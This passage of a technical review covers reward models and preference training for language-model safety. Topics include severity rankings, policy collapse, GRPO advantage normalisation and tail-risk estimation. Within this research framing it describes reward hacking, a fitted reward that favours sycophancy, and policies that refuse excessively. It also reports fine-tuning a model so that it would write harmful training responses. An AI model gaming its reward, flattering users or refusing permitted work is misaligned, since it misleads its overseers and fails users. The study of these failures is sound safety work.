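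The advantage also did not appear on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, where pairwise training slightly improved the order of the rejected responses. The severity of physical consequences may be a more consistent scale for a model to learn than general quality. Harmful text could resemble either dataset, because crowdworkers often disagree about which of two responses is more harmful.

### Good rankings from a broken policy

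The driving policies could rank responses well but still fail to write usable ones. After training on four-response lists, a Llama 2 7B policy put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists. When it wrote its own responses, 96% of them degenerated, mostly into repeating the fragment "textt". Li and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in 14 of the 17 base models they tried. Such a policy would appear very safe on a test that only counted harmful outputs.

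Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the policy's final hidden states, the vectors that the output layer converts into probabilities for the next token. During training, these vectors moved in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected responses. They call the average movement the common-mode offset. The output layer turns this offset into a higher score for one token, and the policy can begin to repeat that token once the increase exceeds the score advantage the base model gives its usual next token.

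Adding the offset to an untrained base model reproduced the collapse, but random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from a collapsed policy's token scores reduced the share of degenerate responses on 60 test prompts from 100% to 0%.

Shift-invariance explains only part of this, because the scores here are log-probabilities and one shift δ of the hidden states changes them by different amounts. For small shifts, the change for response y is approximately

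$$\Delta s(y)\approx g_y\cdot\delta,\qquad g_y=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\bigl(w_{y_t}-E_{v\sim p_t}[w_v]\bigr)$$

where w_v is the output layer's vector for token v, p_t is the policy's distribution at position t, and |y| is the number of tokens. A pairwise loss reacts only to the difference between the two responses' values of g_y·δ. It therefore restrains the shift along one direction, on average, and leaves it nearly free in all the others.

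In four collapsing runs, the offset alone lowered both preferred and rejected scores by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 in an average list, so it had little effect on the loss.

Losses that share this invariance differ greatly in practice, so the invariance doesn't explain why the offset becomes destructive. Li and colleagues compared how large the gap per token must be before each loss's gradient nearly vanishes. SimPO, in the table, is a pairwise method that uses average log-probabilities and a target margin, with no reference model. All the policies started from Llama 2 7B and were trained on pairs from UltraFeedback. The last column shows how often an independent reward model preferred the trained policy's response to the base model's.

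| Loss | Gap demanded per token | Degenerate responses | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |

Direct preference optimisation adds up the log-probability ratios over a whole response, so it needs only a small gap at each token. SimPO's responses were seldom repetitive but often turned into strings of unrelated words. When all the weights were updated and the model was trained for three times as long, 80% of its responses became degenerate.

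Among 17 Llama 2 policies trained on UltraFeedback, those that ranked unseen responses more accurately tended to write worse responses (correlation −0.78). Ranking accuracy is therefore poor evidence of safety for policies trained directly on preference data.

A separate reward model can't collapse in this way because it doesn't write text. If its last step multiplies the final hidden vector by a set of weights, a shift in that vector shared by every response adds the same constant to every score. This matters mainly when scores are compared with a fixed threshold.

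Li and colleagues prevented the collapse in four base models by keeping the offset out of part of the loss and penalising it directly. The resulting policies still ranked 94–96% of response pairs correctly.

### Teaching a reward model about severity

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a separate reward model and gave it explicit information about severity. The model takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input, and scores how well the last response complies with the policy. A company could therefore change its rules without training a new reward model.

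To create the severity data, the researchers had a language model list types of violation within each category, such as violence, and rank them by repeatedly picking the most severe type left. This is the worst-first procedure described earlier, but the researchers didn't train on a worst-first likelihood. They also had a language model write increasingly strict policies, starting with one that banned only the most severe types and adding milder types in later ones. They kept a pair of policies only if they were 95% confident that the stricter one flagged more than 95% of the responses the more lenient one flagged.

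In the email example, a lenient policy might ban ready-to-use instructions for getting into someone's account, while a strict one also bans general descriptions of how people do it. Response D breaks both policies, and C breaks only the strict one. The reward model learns that the same response should score lower under the stricter policy. (The formula in the paper has the two policies the other way round, which would teach the opposite.)

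These training pairs vary the rules and keep the response fixed, so they don't directly compare two harmful responses. The researchers also trained on 83,000 comparisons from Safe RLHF and tested all versions of the model on both kinds of pair.

| Reward model | Same response, two policies (BeaverTails) | Same response, two policies (WildGuardMix) | Two responses (Safe RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before training | 60.5% | 59.8% | 64.2% |
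| No severity pairs or invented categories | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Severity pairs only | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| Severity pairs and invented categories | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |

The invented categories are extra rules, each written for a particular conversation, under which its response counts as safe or unsafe. They helped the model classify responses under unfamiliar policies but had little effect on how well it ordered responses by severity. Almost all of the improvement in severity ordering came from the severity pairs, including about ten percentage points on the Safe RLHF comparisons. This is evidence that a reward model can learn severity if its training data include such pairs.

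The same procedure produced the training pairs and the first two test sets. Jiang and colleagues say that the test shows whether the model learned the intended order, and they do not claim that it would generalise to pairs built in a completely different way. When two of the researchers checked 100 of the policy pairs by hand, they agreed with the intended order 85% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the language models that wrote the policies may have passed on their own biases, and they did not study whether a model trained with the reward could learn to exploit it.

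They also tried requiring a minimum gap between the scores under the two policies. On a smaller model, performance was best with no minimum. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.890 to 0.757 on a benchmark of unfamiliar policies, and more than doubled the calibration error. The training pairs show that one policy is stricter but not by how much, so a fixed minimum adds an assumption that the data don't support. The margin built into HPS may be questionable for the same reason.

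The researchers then trained a policy with reinforcement learning, using the reward model and a separate helpfulness score. The table gives the averages over five sets of safety rules.

| Source of the safety reward | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 8B, a safety classifier | 0.73 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.81 | 4.8 |

The configurable model produced the best combination of safety and helpfulness, but under all five sets of rules its policies were less safe than those trained with Llama 3.1's judgements. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to excessive refusals by the Llama-trained policies. They did not train any policies with the version without severity pairs, so the effect of those pairs on unsafe outputs is unknown. They used only a pairwise reward loss, so it is also unknown whether a listwise loss would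 have used the severity order better.

### A Plackett-Luce reward that people can inspect

Of the four studies, only Gaebler and colleagues fit a separate reward model with the Plackett-Luce likelihood. Their reward is a weighted sum of 89 scores, each for one behaviour, such as facilitating a harmful act or overstating certainty. A language model assigns the scores, and the researchers fit the weights to about 800 rankings using the best-first likelihood.

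An important predecessor, OpenAI's rule-based rewards from 2024, also used criteria written in ordinary language to shape a policy's behaviour during training. Gaebler and colleagues also borrowed its method of instructing a model to write responses with particular properties, because repeated sampling often produces little variety. These instructions are useful for the bottom of a ranking, since a well-behaved model rarely writes harmful responses unless told to. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the models they used, refused to write the milder harmful responses until they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from another model.

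To test control over the reward, researchers increased the weights on four helpfulness scores and left the weights on harm unchanged. They then fine-tuned three models on the top-scoring responses. As the helpfulness weights rose, all three models became more helpful and more harmful, including on types of harmful request left out of training.

Gaebler and colleagues made this trade-off likely by using only prompts for which annotators had judged the more helpful of two responses to be less safe. Their experiment shows that a developer can choose a point along the trade-off by changing a few weights. They didn't test whether another ranking loss would have given better starting weights.

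The fitted weights reveal a problem that would be hard to see in a neural reward model. Gemma 3 12B ranked the responses by Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the likelihood fitted to its rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight. It therefore rewarded bending judgement towards what the user wanted to hear. The likelihood rewards any trait that goes along with a high rank, whether or not the judge was supposed to value it.

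Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive positive weights and desirable ones could not receive negative weights. Policies trained on this version behaved much like the others. The constraint prevents the harmful behaviour itself from being rewarded, whichever end of the ranking the loss emphasises, but it can't help with harms that none of the 89 scores measures.

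## Do errors at the bottom matter once a policy is trained on the reward?

In reinforcement learning, misordering the lowest-scoring responses usually matters little, because training makes all of them less likely. Scoring a harmful response above the policy's current average matters much more, because training makes that response more likely. The order at the bottom still matters in some cases, such as when every response the policy writes is harmful.

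The figures for the email example are original calculations, and so are the win rates and probabilities at the end, which use a published formula.

### Which responses gain probability

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy that answers a single prompt by choosing from a fixed set of responses. Each response y has a feature vector φ(y) and a logit ℓ(y) = φ(y)·θ, where θ is the vector of weights adjusted in training. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The analysis assumes exact gradients, so each update accounts for every response rather than a small sample.

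Write r(y) for the reward and V for the policy's average reward. The logit of response y then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,\bigl(r(z)-V\bigr)\,\phi(z)\cdot\phi(y)$$

The first term is the effect of y on itself, and it is negative whenever y scores below average. With exact gradients V never falls, so a response that starts below average stays below average. The sum is the effect of the other responses on y, which is zero if they share no features with y.

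Suppose that the policy answers the email request with A 10% of the time, B 50%, C 30% and D 10%, and that the four responses share no features. The table shows each response's advantage, r − V, under four sets of scores.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Average | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.6 | +1.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| C and D swapped: 3, 2, 0, 1 | 1.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
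| B and C swapped: 3, 1, 2, 0 | 1.4 | +1.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| D highest: 2, 1, 0, 3 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

Swapping C and D leaves both harmful responses below average, so both lose probability. Swapping B and C puts C above average. C's logit then rises at a rate of 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6), slightly faster than A's 0.16. A has the higher score, but C rises faster because the policy already produces it three times as often as A.

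This is bad news for heavier late-stage weights, which mostly penalise the swap between C and D.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also focus on whether a response is correctly scored as above or below average. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and compared the reward model's advantages with those of a larger "gold" reward model. With ordinary training, the share of responses whose advantage had the wrong sign grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. They then gave less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's last layer, and reversed the update for those whose sign flipped most easily. For the smallest policy, this raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 21% to 60%, but a slightly larger policy did not improve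 (66.9% before, 66.0% after).

### Unlikely and mediocre responses

Because the formula includes the probability π(y), errors on responses the policy rarely writes have little effect. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on such responses, the policies trained on them stay close together. The guarantee is narrow, though, because the combined probability it allows for these responses shrinks exponentially with training time. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the largest reward error is 2, the policies are guaranteed to stay within 1% of each other for one unit of training time only if the combined probability is below about 1 in 2 million. For two units, the limit is about 1 in 50 billion. The policies may well stay close at higher probabilities too.

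Their main theorem concerns mediocre responses, which score above the initial average but below the best response. If the policy writes a mediocre response much more often than the best one, training first shifts the policy toward the mediocre response, where it can stall for an arbitrarily long time. Giving the mediocre response a very low score prevents this, so an error in the reward can speed up learning.

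Let p be the initial probability of the best response. The time to reach a nearly optimal policy grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the correct reward, and at most as fast as p^(−1) with the error. Ignoring constants, these bounds differ only by a factor of about three when p is one in a million, although the real gap may be larger. In a simulation with five responses, the best had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5% to 15%, while the mediocre one had a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50%. The policy moved to the mediocre response and stalled there. When the researchers lowered the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

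So a harmful response doesn't have to score highest to make the policy unsafe. If C scores in the middle and the policy writes it often, training can settle on C for a long time before it reaches A. Under the same theorem, giving B, the one-sentence refusal, a very low score would count as a beneficial error, since it could speed up the move to A. But an error that puts B below C could also teach the policy to write C.

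A severity ranking gives the milder harmful response a kind of partial credit. Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each constraint satisfied could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct answers taught it both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked well.

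### Harm-aware accuracy

Standard ranking accuracy counts every misordered pair as an error. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a misordered pair if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. ("Harm" here means harm to training, not harmful content.) For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the reward model passes if

$$r(y^-)<\max\{r(y^+),\,\bar V\}$$

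where V̄ is the average score of a sample of the policy's responses. In the email example, this measure forgives the swap between C and D but not the one between B and C.

To test it, they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models on general prompts, using a separate reward model as the "true" reward. The table shows how well each kind of accuracy predicted the increase in true reward, measured by Spearman rank correlations calculated here from the published results.

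| Language model | Standard accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy did better for the two Llama models and about the same for the others. With only 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 could easily be chance. When the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, instead of on the training prompts, the correlations were negative.

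Both measures can miss a large drop in the true reward. InternLM2 1.8B ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet training Llama 3.2 1B on it lowered the true reward by 1.945, while the other twelve reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. InternLM2's harm-aware accuracy was 85.0%, the same as that of a reward model that raised the true reward by 0.389. When used to train OLMo, however, InternLM2 raised the true reward more than any of the other twelve.

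The theory therefore explains why some ranking errors have little effect on the trained policy, but it doesn't yet give developers a reliable way to choose a reward model. The experiments measured general quality, so they don't show how often the trained policies wrote something harmful.

### When the order at the bottom counts

A low-scoring response can gain probability instead of losing it if it shares features with a high-scoring one. A and D are both detailed and practical, so training that favours A may also favour D. Suppose the policy writes A and B 40% of the time each, C 15% and D 5%, and is trained on their correct scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. All feature vectors have length 1, and those of A and D have a dot product of 0.8. D's low score lowers its logit at a rate of 0.11, but A's high score raises it at a rate of 0.27. D's probability rises at first, even though D has the lowest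 score.

In this case, scoring D at −10 instead of 0 helps, because D's probability then falls from the start. But A gains hardly any probability, because the updates that lower D's probability now also limit A's.

Severity also matters when the policy writes mostly harmful responses, because the average score is then low enough for one of them to score above it. Suppose the policy writes A 1% of the time, B 4%, C 45% and D 50%. If the reward model swaps the scores of C and D, the average is 0.61 and D scores 1, so training makes the step-by-step instructions more likely. With the correct scores, training would make C more likely instead, which is still bad but less so.

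GRPO has this problem whenever every response in a group is harmful. As in the earlier example, it makes the two highest-scoring of four harmful responses more likely, and these are the worse two if the reward model has the severity order backwards. When 40% of a policy's responses are harmful, 2.6% of its groups of four are entirely harmful, and this rises to 81% when 95% of its responses are harmful.

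The order also matters when developers use the scores without further training. If every candidate response is harmful, best-of-n selection still shows the user the one that scores highest. A filter that blocks only severe harm needs scores that separate D from C and a threshold that means the same thing for every prompt.

### Rare responses at deployment scale

A response can be too rare to affect training and still reach many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the model will produce one harmful output a day on average.

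They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful response, first when the model answered once, choosing the most likely token at each step, and then when it answered 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
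| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A better reward model can't do much about responses that the policy never writes during training. Each of the main runs by Shang and colleagues sampled about 78,000 responses (9,808 prompts, four responses each, two passes). If each response had a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful in some particular way, a run of that size would have about an 8% chance of producing at least one example. The reward model's score for such a response would therefore probably never enter the training, however accurate it was. A filter, by contrast, scores every response before a user sees it.

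Developers could look for these rare responses deliberately. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample from that version, and then correct for the change. If p is the original model, q the unsafe version and h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the probability of harm is

$$P(\text{harm})=E_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\right]$$

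This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It is designed for measurement, but the harmful samples could also be added to the ranked lists that train a reward model. Small changes in the wording of a request can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is little evidence of a low probability for another.

Predicting these risks before release remains difficult. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of simulating deployment loses resolution when events are rare enough. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested a method that extrapolates from the riskiest evaluation inputs. On real prompts marked toxic, the method underestimated the chance of an offensive first word for all eleven models.

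### The cost of a very low score

With GRPO, giving a harmful response an extremely low score can weaken what the policy learns from the other responses in the group, because that score shifts the group's average and inflates the standard deviation used to scale every advantage.

Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, and only the last is harmful. The table shows the effect of lowering the last reward to −10, and how two alternatives to GRPO would handle the same rewards.

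| Rewards and method | First | Second | Third | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0, −1 with GRPO | 1.18 | 0.51 | −0.17 | −1.52 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, −10 with GRPO | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −1.73 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, −10 without dividing | 3.13 | 2.63 | 2.13 | −7.88 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, −10 with a bounded penalty | 0.99 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −1.64 |

With GRPO, the gap in advantage between the best and worst acceptable responses shrinks from 1.35 to 0.22, while the harmful response's negative advantage barely grows, because no advantage in a group of four can go below −√3 (about −1.73). The developer therefore loses most of the information about quality and gains very little extra safety.

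The third response also changes sign. If it were a milder harmful response, like C, the extreme penalty on D would make the policy more likely to produce it. Ono and colleagues warn that a large error on one response can move the average and flip the signs of others. The effect fades once the policy stops producing D, because D no longer lowers the average.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that as one reward becomes more extreme, the differences among the other advantages shrink to zero. They then shifted one reward in each of 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses to mathematics problems. A shift of four standard deviations, measured over the whole dataset, left 14.5% of the original contrast among the other responses, and a shift of 16 left 3.6%. Even the smaller shift was about 28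 times the typical spread within a group, because rewards usually varied much less within a group than across the dataset.

A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which preserves the gaps between acceptable responses but not their signs. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the key difference between these algorithms. Li and colleagues instead measure rewards from a robust centre and pass the differences through a curve that flattens at the extremes, which kept 52% of the contrast at the larger shift. The last row of the table uses a simplified version with the median as the centre, and the third response keeps its negative sign.

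ListMLE is unlikely to cause this problem by itself, because its gradient on the worst response's score shrinks once that score is far below the rest. A fixed penalty that a developer adds for harmful content is a more likely cause.

Normalisation causes the opposite problem when scores are close together. If four harmful responses score −5.00, −5.01, −5.02 and −5.03, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if they were a full point apart, so tiny and possibly random differences determine which harmful responses it reinforces. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise when rewards are close together. Removing the division improved both quality and diversity in its experiments with a Bradley-Terry-style reward.

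### The case for accuracy at the top

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that developers should concentrate on the other end of the ranking. Their theory uses the best policy for the reinforcement-learning objective with a drift penalty of strength β. They assume that the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model only shuffles which response gets which reward. If g(u) is the true reward of a response that the reward model scores u, the trained policy beats the starting policy with probability

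$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The exponential gives high scores far more weight than low ones. With β = 0.1 and correct scores, the win rate is 90.0%. The next table shows the win rate when the reward model reverses the order of the best or worst responses and scores the rest correctly.

| Share of responses reversed | Best responses reversed | Worst responses reversed |
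|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 59.5% | 89.8% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. They refined each rubric by asking a model what distinguished two responses, then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The pairs came from either a good model or a stronger, "great" one. The accuracy columns show how often the rubric agreed with the judge on pairs of strong or weak responses, and the last two columns show the policy's win rate against a stronger version of the model.

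| Rubric | Accuracy, strong responses | Accuracy, weak responses | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair best supports their argument. The great pair gave higher accuracy on strong responses, lower accuracy on weak ones, and better policies. The last two rows are evidence against it, since adding diversity lowered accuracy on strong responses and raised it on weak ones, yet the policies still improved slightly. Comparing good responses also led to more new penalties and prohibitions in the health rubrics, which may be useful for safety even if it does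 less for average quality.

To be accurate at the top, a reward model must keep harmful responses from scoring highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the related point that a reward model has to be reliable wherever optimisation will take the policy. In the same model with β = 0.1, if the worst 1% of responses swapped scores with the best 1%, the trained policy would write one of the worst 1% about 9.5% of the time, compared with 5 times in a million under correct scores. ListMLE's heavy penalty for over-scoring the last-ranked response discourages this error.

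Win rate is also a poor measure of rare harm, because it counts a catastrophic response the same as any other loss. In the last row of the first table in this subsection, reversing the worst half of the responses lowers the win rate by only 0.2 percentage points. But the chance that the policy writes a response from the worst tenth rises from 78 to about 4,260 in a million, a 55-fold increase.
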